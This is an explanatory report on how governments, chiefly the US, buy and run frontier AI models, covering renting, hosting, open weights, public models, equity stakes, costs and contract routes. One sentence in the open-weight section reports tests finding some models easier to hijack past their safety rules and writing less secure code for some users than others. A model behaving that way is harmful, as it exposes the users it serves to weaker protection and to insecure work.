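# How governments buy, audit and maintain frontier AI systems

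## What a government buys when it buys frontier AI

Frontier AI procurement is the purchase by public bodies of the most capable general-purpose AI models, along with the computers and skilled labour that go with them. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models, release new versions every few months, and mostly keep them on machines they control. Officials use the models to summarise documents, write software and answer questions, often through a chat window much like the one private customers use. The buyer seldom takes possession of anything, and the model that staff use in December may differ from the one the agency tested in June. Much of the difficulty arises because procurement rules developed around goods that buyers take possession of and that stay the same after testing.

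### Models, weights and tokens

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, defines a model as the result of an algorithm "trained" on a set of data. Chatbots use large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a sequence from the words before it, according to *Enhancing Acquisition Outcomes with Artificial Intelligence* (Barlow, Forbes and colleagues, 2024). During training, the developer's computers predict the next word in a stretch of text, compare the prediction with the actual word, and adjust a very large set of numbers so that the prediction would have been slightly better. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training then shape the model to follow instructions and decline certain requests.

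The weights are the numbers left at the end of training, stored as files. Running the model requires only a copy of these files and suitable computers, so anyone without a copy depends on somebody who has one.

Running a trained model is called inference. Software first splits the incoming text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Suppliers commonly charge by the token for both input and output, so the bill depends on how the agency uses the model. The Tribune's *McKinsey flags looming AI spending surge for US agencies* reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, routinely use five to thirty times as many tokens as a simple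 chatbot query.

### What is for sale

Most agencies start by buying access to a running model. They pay by subscription or per token, send text to the model and receive text back. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, runs a platform called USAi that gives federal staff this kind of access to several companies' models.

A copy of the weights is more durable. Some developers publish their weights, and a government can run these open-weight models without the developer. The companies with the strongest models generally guard their weights, since a copy would give away the product. Government-hosted deployment is a middle course in which the supplier's model runs on computers that the state owns or has accredited. The state controls the machines, but the supplier keeps its rights in the model, and only the supplier can produce the next version.

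A government needs computing capacity to run a model's weights, and it can rent or build that capacity. According to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a budget line that had no money in the two years before.

A government also buys the work of engineers, who connect the model to the agency's records, write its standing instructions, build tests and sometimes fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower body of material. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems that GAO examined said that the quality of the vendor's services affected results more than the quality of the algorithms. Only four of the thirteen systems in GAO's sample used generative AI, so this may not fully apply to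 frontier models, but the general point is plausible because a general-purpose model can't draw on an agency's files until somebody connects it to them.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a benefits official asks a chatbot to summarise a forty-page appeal, and the agency rents access to the model. The request begins on a government computer, where the state controls nearly everything, including who may log in, which documents staff may submit and what records the system keeps. The agency's application then adds standing instructions (such as "cite the page for every claim") and perhaps passages from a database of past decisions. The agency or its contractor writes that application and can change it at will. The request then reaches a gateway, the last point at which the state can act alone, where it can log the request, strip out names, block it or choose which company's model will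 receive it.

The text then reaches the supplier's service, which often runs in a third company's data centre. The supplier's software checks the account and converts the text to tokens. It may also add its own instructions and block some requests with filters. Specialised processors that hold the model's weights then run inference. The supplier chooses which version of the model answers, unless the contract specifies one. The supplier may also filter the answer, and it counts the tokens for billing. The state has only the control over this process that it wrote into its contract. For instance, GSA's terms for USAi limit how vendors can access chat data.

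The summary comes back through the gateway to the official's screen, and control returns to the state. The agency can store the summary, check it against the file or discard it, but this control is less meaningful if the official doesn't read the forty pages.

In a government-hosted deployment, the model runs on the state's machines. The agency can then keep prompts and answers on its own network and, if the contract allows, decide when to install a new version. It still cannot tell from the weights why the model gave a particular answer.

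### The stages of a purchase

GAO divides a federal purchase into phases before, during and after the contract award. A more detailed breakdown has six stages, each based on an assumption about the product.

The buyer first writes a requirement, assuming it can describe what the product must do in enough detail to tell success from failure later. It then issues a solicitation inviting offers, assuming that several sellers exist and that the market it surveyed will still exist when they reply. At award, it settles price and terms. US rules allow a firm fixed price where requirements are reasonably definite. Where requirements are too vague for that, the rules provide for cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays the supplier's allowable costs.

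The next stage is acceptance, when the buyer tests what the supplier delivered and assumes it will use the same product it tested. In planning upkeep, the buyer assumes that the product will age in ways its owner can notice, and that the owner will decide when to modify it. In planning disposal, the buyer assumes there will be an object to sell, scrap or store.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for US agencies, has already relaxed some of these assumptions for AI. Its April 2025 guidance, M-25-22, encourages agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract and throughout the systems' life. Before deployment, an agency must also obtain an authorization to operate, which is an official's formal decision that the security risk is acceptable. For the end of a contract, OMB directs agencies to work with the vendor on the terms covering rights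 and data, and says little about physical goods, because rights and data are what remain after a rental.

### Where the assumptions fail

Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the US Transportation Department, told a forum that buying AI is "completely different than buying a tank or a truck or even buying cloud services". He said that market research from six months earlier is out of date by the time an agency writes the contract (GovCIO Media & Research, *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*).

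After delivery, a frontier language model's weights do not change while people use it, so it poorly fits GAO's description of AI systems as continuously learning from experience, which follows a definition in federal statute. The model changes when the developer substitutes a new version, rewrites the standing instructions or retunes the filters. This matters to a buyer because a contract can govern a company's decision to change its product. A fixed model can still become less reliable, an effect GAO calls model drift, for example when users' questions become less like the material it was trained on.

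A language model is harder to specify than a tank. An army can list the speed, range and armour it wants from a tank and measure each of them. A language model accepts any text, and the same text can produce different answers on different occasions because the software picks among probable tokens. The buyer can demand a certain score on a set of test questions, but the score covers only those questions. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests of AI do not yet exist. Governments can't fully specify a human consultant either, so they describe the outcome they want and supervise the work, and OMB recommends much the same for AI. The comparison is fair except in scale, because a single model may answer thousands of officials at once and a fault in it reaches all of them.

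A supplier that holds the only running copy of a model can retire a version, change its terms or end a low-priced offer. The government can also cause a loss of service. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, and the defense secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier. In either case, staff who relied on the model have to find another.

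The shortage of suppliers is easy to miss because so many firms sell AI services. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports that 87 percent of the firms with federal AI contracts hold only one or two of them. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) lists Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the largest vendors, and these firms are known mainly for building systems and supplying staff. Far fewer firms develop frontier models, so two contractors bidding against each other may well be reselling the same one. In July 2025, the Defense Department made agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

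| Product | Change after delivery | Specification in advance | Supplier's power to alter or withdraw | Number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | When the army modifies it | Largely possible | Cannot take it back, but can withhold parts and technical data | Very few |
| Office software licence | Regular updates, which the buyer can often delay | Largely possible, function by function | Weak over an installed copy, strong over a subscription | Few, with usable substitutes |
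| Cloud service | Frequent, behind fairly stable interfaces | Possible for storage, speed and uptime | Strong, usually with notice | Few large ones |
| Rented frontier model | With each new version or setting | Possible only in part, through sample tests | Strong | Few |

Buying frontier AI shares some problems with other government purchases, so "completely different" overstates the contrast. There are few tank makers too, and GAO has found lower readiness and higher costs where the Defense Department lacked the data rights it needed for its weapons. Cloud suppliers can already cut off their customers. A rented frontier model is unusual because it combines the problems in the first two columns. The buyer cannot specify the model's behaviour and so has to rely on tests, but every new version puts the old test results in doubt. A government that holds the weights can prevent unwanted changes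 and keep the supplier from withdrawing the model, but it still cannot specify the model's behaviour.

### How much the United States spends

*From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 1,743 federal AI contracts with effective dates from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated (legally committed) $7.2 billion under these contracts. The potential value was $91.8 billion, which includes work the government may never order. The Defense Department held 98.9 percent of that potential value. Civilian sums were much smaller, with $197 million for Commerce and $138 million for Health and Human Services. Only 28 of 441 agencies had AI contracts.

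$7.2 billion over about thirty months averages a little under $3 billion a year. The government committed about $793 billion to contracts of every kind in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026), so by this count AI accounts for less than half of one percent of that total.

The count includes any contract whose description contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This covers image recognition and consultancy as well as frontier models, and there is no way to separate out a figure for frontier models alone. The count also misses AI that comes as part of another product. For example, GSA once bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot it had not asked for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, based an earlier total on contracts that explicitly mention AI or machine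 learning, and warned that it missed key transactions.

Growth figures need even more care. Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose 966 percent from the $675 million in their 2024 study, but their batches of contracts cover periods of different lengths, so this is not an annual rate. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) reports $5.6 billion in obligations over three fiscal years that largely overlap with the earlier study, and growth of just 6 percent. Because the results depend so heavily on method, the safest reading is that spending runs to billions of dollars a year and that how fast it is growing is uncertain.

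Contract totals miss much civilian use because of low-priced introductory deals. In 2025 some suppliers offered federal agencies their tools for as little as $1, so an agency could equip its whole staff and add almost nothing to the total. The number of uses is a better measure here. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses in the 2025 federal inventory, including pilots and retired systems. NASA's entry went from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, so it covers almost none of the activity behind the contract totals.

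Budget requests contain much larger figures. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal", the trade publication MeriTalk reports. Headings like these can cover a lot of hardware. Of the $13.4 billion requested for "AI and autonomy" a year earlier, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Congress must also approve the money before the Pentagon can spend it. The 2027 plan counts on $350 billion from reconciliation, a procedure by which a Senate majority can pass budget measures without the other party's votes, and the whole $4.2 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure depends on it. After Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This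 Week in Palantalk* reported analysts' view that reconciliation will probably not be viable once the new Congress sits in January.

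## Renting, hosting, building or owning the capability

The Pentagon wants $46 billion for its "sovereign AI arsenal", and the money would pay for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Owning the computers would give the state more control than renting them, but the state would still need a model to run on them. The table lists seven ways to hold a frontier capability, roughly in order of increasing state control. The order is rough because a small shareholding may give the state less say over a running model than a copy of the weights would.

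| Arrangement | What the state obtains | Who can switch the model off | What the state pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented access | Answers from a model on the supplier's machines | The supplier or its data-centre company | A price per token or per user |
| Government-hosted deployment | A supplier's model on accredited machines | The state, though the supplier can end the licence or withhold new versions | Licence, computers and staff |
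| Open-weight model | A lasting copy of the weights | The state, if it runs the computers | Computers and staff |
| Advance purchase commitment | A promise of a future product | Depends on what the supplier delivers | Little or nothing until delivery, then an agreed sum |
| Publicly built model | Weights, training methods and the people who understand them | The state, including the legislature that funds it | Computers and researchers, again for each generation |
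| Shareholding | Part of the profits, perhaps votes or a veto | The company, unless the veto covers it | The price of the shares |
| Nationalisation | The company and everything it owns | The state | Compensation, then all running costs |

### Renting and hosting a supplier's model

Renting access has the lowest initial cost, with introductory prices of $1 in 2025. The agency can also leave quickly, which is useful when a rival may release a better model within months. The risk is that either side can end the service, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed.

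Governments can host a supplier's model on their own computers. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. A supplier can't remotely shut down a model on a disconnected network, but it can still let the licence lapse or decline to supply the next version, and an old model loses value quickly as its rivals improve. The government also pays for the machines whether or not anyone uses them. Some suppliers will hesitate to agree because every extra site that holds the weights is another place from which somebody could steal them.

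### Open-weight models and how far they trail

A developer cannot recall weights it has published. An agency that downloads them depends on the developer only for the next model. It can run the current one for as long as it has suitable computers, and can fine-tune it within the terms of the licence without asking for further permission.

The weak point is the supply of future models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI and says American releases are voluntary and occasional, so nobody can plan around them. Independent tests have found the Chinese models much easier to hijack, or to persuade to ignore their safety rules, than American ones, and several write less secure code for some users than for others. Governments still use them. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released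 a version of its Sea-Lion language model built on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba.

The institute proposes that Congress give American developers the protection they want from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. In exchange, they would release capable open-weight models on a fixed schedule, after independent risk evaluations. For a public buyer, the schedule would be nearly as useful as the models, because an agency could plan its servers and tests around it. The institute concedes that few models may qualify, since each must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's other products.

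How far open-weight models trail the best models depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the lag was about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. Both estimates are older than the models now on sale. They also rest mainly on public tests, which developers can train towards, and a lag that is short on average can be long for a particular agency's work. An agency therefore has to run its own comparison and repeat it. If a new model takes the lead every four months, the lead will change about a dozen times over the four-year life of a server.

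### When hosting costs less than renting

Suppose a large agency sends two trillion tokens a year to a rented model and receives half a trillion back. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the agency pays $8 million for input and $10 million for output, or $18 million a year. Hosting an open-weight model saves money only if it costs less than that per year and the model is good enough.

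The number of servers is the hardest part to estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published figures for one day of its own service in early 2025, when an average of about 227 servers with eight processors each took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. Our agency's annual volume is a little over three days of that traffic, which two servers running day and night could handle at DeepSeek's efficiency. Our agency will be far less efficient, because its staff work mostly in office hours, while DeepSeek kept hundreds of machines busy together and more than half of its input repeated text it had already processed. We therefore allow ten times as many servers, or twenty.

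The prices that follow are round assumptions, and a real buyer would replace them with quotations:

- A server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, or $125,000 a year.
- It draws 20 kilowatts with cooling, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to about $17,500 a year.
- Fifteen engineers and security staff cost $300,000 each with overheads, or $4.5 million.
- Secure space, storage, networks and security approval add $2 million.

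Twenty servers then cost $2.85 million a year, bringing the total to $9.35 million, about half the rental bill. If *v* is the volume as a multiple of the original, then in millions of dollars, renting costs 18*v* and hosting costs 6.5 + 2.85*v*. The two costs are equal when *v* is about 0.43.

| Tokens a year (input / output) | Rented frontier model | Open-weight model on the agency's servers | Same open-weight model from a commercial host |
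|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 trillion / 0.05 trillion | $1.8 million | $6.8 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.86 trillion / 0.21 trillion | $7.7 million | $7.7 million | $0.9 million |
| 2 trillion / 0.5 trillion | $18 million | $9.4 million | $2 million |
| 20 trillion / 5 trillion | $180 million | $35 million | $20 million |

The last column assumes a commercial price of 50 cents per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, which weakens the financial case for hosting. Anyone with servers can offer an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute points out that competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. An agency that is content with an open-weight model can therefore get most of the saving without owning servers. On these figures, its own servers would cost more than a commercial host however heavily it used them, because the machines alone cost more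 per token than the host charges. Using idle nights for work that can wait would narrow the gap, but the agency would still have to justify the extra cost by the need for secrecy or the need to keep working when a supplier withdraws.

Labour costs are a bigger risk to the saving than errors in the server estimate. Hosting stays below $18 million until the agency needs about eighty machines. But if the agency can't recruit staff and hires twenty-five contractors at $500,000 each, the yearly cost rises to $17.35 million and the saving over the rented frontier model nearly disappears.

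Whether a model is "good enough" can also be judged in money. If an average request has 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the agency makes 500 million requests a year. Suppose the open-weight model fails on one more request in a hundred, and each failure takes five minutes of an official's time at $60 an hour. The five million extra failures would cost $25 million, nearly three times what hosting saved. A small difference in quality can therefore outweigh a large difference in price, at least where somebody has to correct the mistakes.

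Agents use many more tokens than chatbots, so their spread would move many agencies down the table, to volumes where a cheap model saves the most. But an agent's errors also compound over a long task. If each step succeeds independently, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right completes a fifty-step task about 61 percent of the time, and one that gets 98 percent right completes it about 36 percent of the time. An agency might sensibly send its routine summaries to a cheap model and rent the best one for long tasks.

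### Promising to buy before the product exists

A government that wants something no supplier yet sells can promise to buy it. In July 2020, under Operation Warp Speed, the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million vaccine doses, but only after the regulator authorised the vaccine and the companies delivered it. The companies bore the risk of failure, and the promise gave them a reason to build factories early.

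The same device could secure a frontier model that runs on a disconnected network, or regular open-weight releases for public use. The state would obtain a place in the queue and some influence over the design. Whether it could also switch the model off, or keep it running, would depend on whether the contract provided the weights or only access. The trigger for payment is difficult to define because no authority decides whether a language model works, as a regulator does when it authorises a vaccine. A fixed test score also becomes outdated, so a model that meets a two-year-old target may be far behind what everybody else is using. A relative standard would work better, such as a result within a stated margin of the best model on sale, measured on tests that the supplier has never seen.

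### Building a public model

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September 2024), Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the state should build the capability itself. They divide AI into four layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. Under their proposal, the government would own data centres, train models on them, organise public data for that purpose and hire the staff, alongside private industry. It would also regulate that industry like a utility. For instance, chip makers, cloud providers and model developers would have to be separate businesses and serve all customers on equal terms.

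Sitaraman and Pascal argue mainly against depending on a sole supplier, which can raise its price, demand concessions, or withhold its product because its leaders disagree with government policy. They cite Elon Musk, who controls the satellite network Starlink and withheld its service from a Ukrainian attack. A public alternative would weaken a supplier's power even if only public bodies used it, because an agency that can do the work itself can turn down a bad offer. People who build models are also better judges of what contractors are selling. A public developer could take on tasks that the market neglects, such as improving veterans' benefits or making AI safe. If a dangerous capability appears, Sitaraman and Pascal would rather accountable officials encountered it first, in a classified facility, than a company with a product to release.

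They find existing American programmes too small and not really public. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, relied on contributions from the dominant companies during its pilot phase. A contractor built and operated the Pentagon's platform for developing AI, which ran on a private cloud.

The obvious objection is that the state lacks the people. Leading researchers earn far more in industry than any public pay scale allows, and they can leave whenever a company makes an offer. Annual budgets are also a problem, because a data centre full of expensive processors loses money every day that a dispute in Congress leaves it idle. And public servants would be duplicating work that several companies already compete to do, using chips from the same few manufacturers. Sitaraman and Pascal anticipate much of this. They answer that the public system would complement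 private ones, and that the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed prove what the government can do. They also see having to hire many technologists as an advantage, since the state has let its own abilities decline.

Their historical examples show that a government can set a technical goal, pay for it and see it through, but not that it can manage without private partners. Du Pont built the plutonium works for the Manhattan Project, Grumman built the lunar lander, and drug companies made the vaccines. The nuclear and space programmes also had no large commercial rivals bidding for the same engineers. The warning about suppliers that withhold service looks stronger since Anthropic's refusal in 2026. How far that counts in favour of a public model depends on one's view of the refusal, because a state that builds its own model avoids suppliers that object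 to mass surveillance as well as those that act arbitrarily.

A government can gain some of these benefits without training a frontier model. A few dozen specialists who can test, host and fine-tune other people's models would improve its bargaining position at a small fraction of the cost, though they couldn't supply a new model if every developer refused to provide one.

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, sort what governments are doing into four approaches. In outsourced provision, the state contracts with private firms, which is quick but deepens its dependence on them. In networked collaboration, it pays universities and research institutes to do the work, as New York does with its Empire AI computing centre. In state-corporate fusion, found in China, it works through companies in which it has a large interest. A public option is the only approach in which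 the state creates and runs the resource directly. Many countries mix these approaches, sometimes within a single layer.

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the clearest examples of a public model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 with open weights, in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and documented how they had trained it. Apertus was never meant to match the strongest commercial models, but anyone can run it, and the Swiss state has the people who know how it works.

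Britain has put its public money mainly into computers. Isambard-AI, a research supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia processors, opened in July 2025, and the government says it wants twenty times as much public research computing by 2030. The European Union also shares supercomputers among its members, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing sites. Its project for open European language models, OpenEuroLLM, began the same month with a budget of about €37 million, roughly a fifth of the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's agreements with the four AI companies. European governments have committed far more to computers than to models, and without a competitive model of their own, they remain customers of whoever has one. Sitaraman and Parek expect research networks to need massive scale and long-term funding to compete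 with private companies for talent.

### Taking a share in a developer

A government that buys shares in an AI company gets part of its profits and usually some votes, but not the right to run the company's model or hold a copy of the weights. The stake is therefore less useful to a public buyer than its price would suggest.

The US government has nevertheless become a shareholder on a large scale. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its number from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the policy. But Cato's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 15 of the 41 deals as closed, four as partly closed and 22 as only announced. The holdings CBS News describes are in chips, steel, minerals and magnets, and none is in a frontier developer.

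Two of these deals show that ownership and control can be separated. The government received about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for up to $8.9 billion, but no seat on the board. In U.S. Steel it holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. For a buyer worried about losing access to a model, a veto over withdrawal would be more useful than a tenth of the profits. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim reports calls for golden shares in AI companies that would take effect when public safety is at risk, and for non-voting shares that would pass AI profits to citizens. The TVA is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public corporation that took over a government dam after Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for it.

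In June, both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were interested in the government taking stakes in AI developers, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). A few weeks later, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was proposing that the leading companies each give 5 percent of their equity to a US sovereign fund. Asked later about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI has been seeking, 5 percent of the company would be worth $70 billion. The Treasury would pay nothing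 for donated shares, but a company that gives away $70 billion may well hope for favourable treatment.

The main objection to government stakes in suppliers is favouritism. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asked who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns stock in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price. In AI this conflict would be constant, because a handful of companies compete for the same agencies. Under Altman's version, the state would own 5 percent of every leading developer, so it would have little reason to prefer one of them. It would still have a reason to prefer them all to a newcomer, or to an open-weight model that earns nobody a profit. Holtz-Eakin recommends that the government promise to buy through long-term contracts instead. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, also dislikes the idea of stakes. BOL News' *Pentagon’s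 Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that he said "I hope not" when asked in September whether the government should take them in AI companies.

Congress has begun to write rules for such holdings, though not for stakes in AI companies. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence policy bill would give the Pentagon a special account and authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026) reports limits of $500 million per investment and 50 percent of a company. Even if the authority covered AI, $500 million would buy less than 0.04 percent of OpenAI at its hoped-for valuation. According to Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, the bill would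 also create an oversight board and require briefings. Another clause would give the Pentagon 30 days to show congressional committees the unredacted terms of its past deals. The committee reportedly voted down an amendment against stakes in businesses with ties to the president, his family or his cabinet.

None of this is law. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, but a motion to open debate on it failed in July on a 50–46 vote, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Democrats, who take over both chambers in January, have promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon's investments.

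### Nationalisation, at once or by degrees

Full nationalisation would give the state the weights, the company's own computers and the right to decide who uses the model, but it would not oblige the researchers to stay. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. At $1.4 trillion, OpenAI alone would cost more than the Senate's entire defence spending bill for 2027, which totals nearly $1.1 trillion. Google's models would be even harder to take over because they come from one part of a much larger business.

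Two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, nonetheless argued in May for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, responds that the state would do better as a referee that also provides places to test new tools. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The R Street Institute (2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that every major technology provokes demands for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. Both sides have a point about incentives. A private owner may release a dangerous product to earn money, but if the state owns the developer, nobody independent is left to regulate it.

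Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predict that the United States will gradually increase its control over AI companies as its security worries grow, a process they call soft nationalisation. The measures include oversight of laboratories, limits on customers and uses, security rules, staff vetting, control over computing capacity and government shareholdings. They expect the government to meet its security needs with some combination of these and to take over companies only as a last resort, because the firms are large, a seizure would meet legal resistance and Americans are attached to private competition. They also observe that the government mostly wants control over a few sensitive applications, which it can have without owning anything.

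Events in 2025 and 2026 fit the broad prediction fairly well. Nobody nationalised a frontier developer, but the government signed agreements with four developers, labelled one of them a supply chain risk after a dispute over permitted uses, asked for billions to build its own infrastructure, and took stakes in chip makers. At the end of September 2026, leading companies signed an agreement with Trump on internal controls, outside audits and security.

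The details fit the theory less well. The September agreement is voluntary, and Trump has rejected calls to slow development, so control has not risen steadily with concern about the technology. Some of the pressure for public shares comes from people who want to spread the profits of AI, which has little to do with national security. The supply chain label was also a way to push a developer out, whereas under the theory, governments mostly draw developers closer. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost anything a government does short of a takeover can count as another lever.

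Its critics argue that the practical obstacles to nationalisation depend on officials continuing to treat AI as an ordinary industry. A government that came to believe a company was about to build something decisive for national survival might quickly find the money and legal authority, and in wartime it could compel production without buying the company. No government has yet acted on such a belief, so the record so far can't settle the disagreement.

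## Choosing the contract and the price

A government that neither trains its own model nor downloads open weights needs a contract with a supplier. US agencies mostly buy by placing an order under a contract that GSA has already negotiated, awarding a new contract under the ordinary procurement rules, or signing an other transaction agreement, which falls outside those rules. The choice affects how soon staff get the model and how much the government can demand of the supplier afterwards.

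### Three routes to a supplier

GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is a catalogue of products and services from approved firms, at prices GSA has negotiated. An agency asks several firms in the catalogue for quotes, compares them and places an order. GAO notes that this counts as full and open competition under the rules, although firms outside the catalogue can't take part. For repeat purchases, the agency can agree terms and prices once and then order on those terms as needed.

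An order under an existing contract is quick because most of the terms are already set, but this also makes them hard to change. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. They couldn't meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one. They then found that its terms didn't let them require the vendor to test and improve the planning features after award.

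To award a new contract, an agency must go through every stage from requirement to award, and a losing bidder can challenge the result. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that the process can take two years, including up to a year for approvals. Streamlined procedures for commercial products can shorten it. The advantage of a new contract is that the agency can ask for the data rights, tests and documents it needs, provided it knows what they are.

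Congress allows the Defense Department and certain other agencies to make other transaction agreements. The Pentagon typically publishes a problem, invites short proposals, and negotiates with the firms it prefers to build a prototype. If the prototype succeeds and the Pentagon chose the firm competitively, it can move to production without another competition. Companies like these agreements because they don't have to set up special cost accounting for the government and can bargain over intellectual property. But the agreements don't automatically include the usual protections, so officials have to remember to ask for them, and GAO has found a risk of reduced accountability and transparency. The firm that wins the prototype may also keep the work for years, even though the competition took place before anybody knew how much the government would buy. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS)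 has been unable to make these agreements since its authority lapsed in October 2024.

| Route | Speed | Competition | Data rights | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule order | Usually fast | Among firms already in the catalogue | Mainly those in GSA's contract | Ordinary procurement rules |
| New contract | Slow, up to two years at VA | Open to any qualified firm | Whatever the agency writes in and the supplier accepts | Ordinary rules, and losing bidders can challenge the award |
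| Other transaction agreement | Usually fast | As wide as the agency makes it, and production may follow without a new contest | Negotiable, with few guaranteed | Less than under the ordinary rules |

### From $1 offers to metered use

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were other transaction agreements. The Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million of the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's agreement. Holding four agreements gives the Pentagon some protection, because it can move work between suppliers without starting a new purchase.

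Civilian agencies bought mainly through GSA. In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a programme that negotiates prices for the whole government. In July OMB directed agencies to consolidate their common purchases through GSA, and in August GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI offered a year of its chatbot for $1 per agency, Anthropic also charged $1, and Google charged 47 cents.

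These offers let agencies try several models for almost nothing when nobody knew which would last. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, search engines that Google later displaced. The suppliers gained users who would be reluctant to switch because of their habits, saved instructions and connected records.

In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements for AI on its classified networks. Changing suppliers is harder on those networks because a replacement must pass its own security approval before anyone can use it.

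In September 2026 GSA's arrangement with OpenAI moved to consumption pricing, under which agencies pay for what they use. GSA had already chosen usage pricing for its USAi platform because it did not expect most employees to use the service heavily. The token prices in the earlier hosting example support that choice. An average request costs 3.6 cents at those prices, so a $20 monthly subscription saves money only if an official makes more than about 26 such requests every working day.

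Agents change this calculation because one that uses ten times as many tokens costs $20 a month at fewer than three tasks a day. A bill that starts low can therefore climb quickly as staff hand over longer jobs. US agencies may not spend more than Congress has given them, so an agency on consumption pricing needs to set a spending cap and decide in advance which work stops when it reaches the cap.

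### What GAO learned from thirteen purchases

For its April 2026 study, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four each at the Defense Department and DHS, three at VA and two at GSA. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, read the supporting documents and interviewed the responsible officials. It also spoke to Commerce Department officials about government-wide work. GAO chose the 13 for their variety, so they don't represent federal purchases as a whole. The contracts also predate OneGov and OMB's current guidance, and GAO looked only briefly at the big purchases of 2025.

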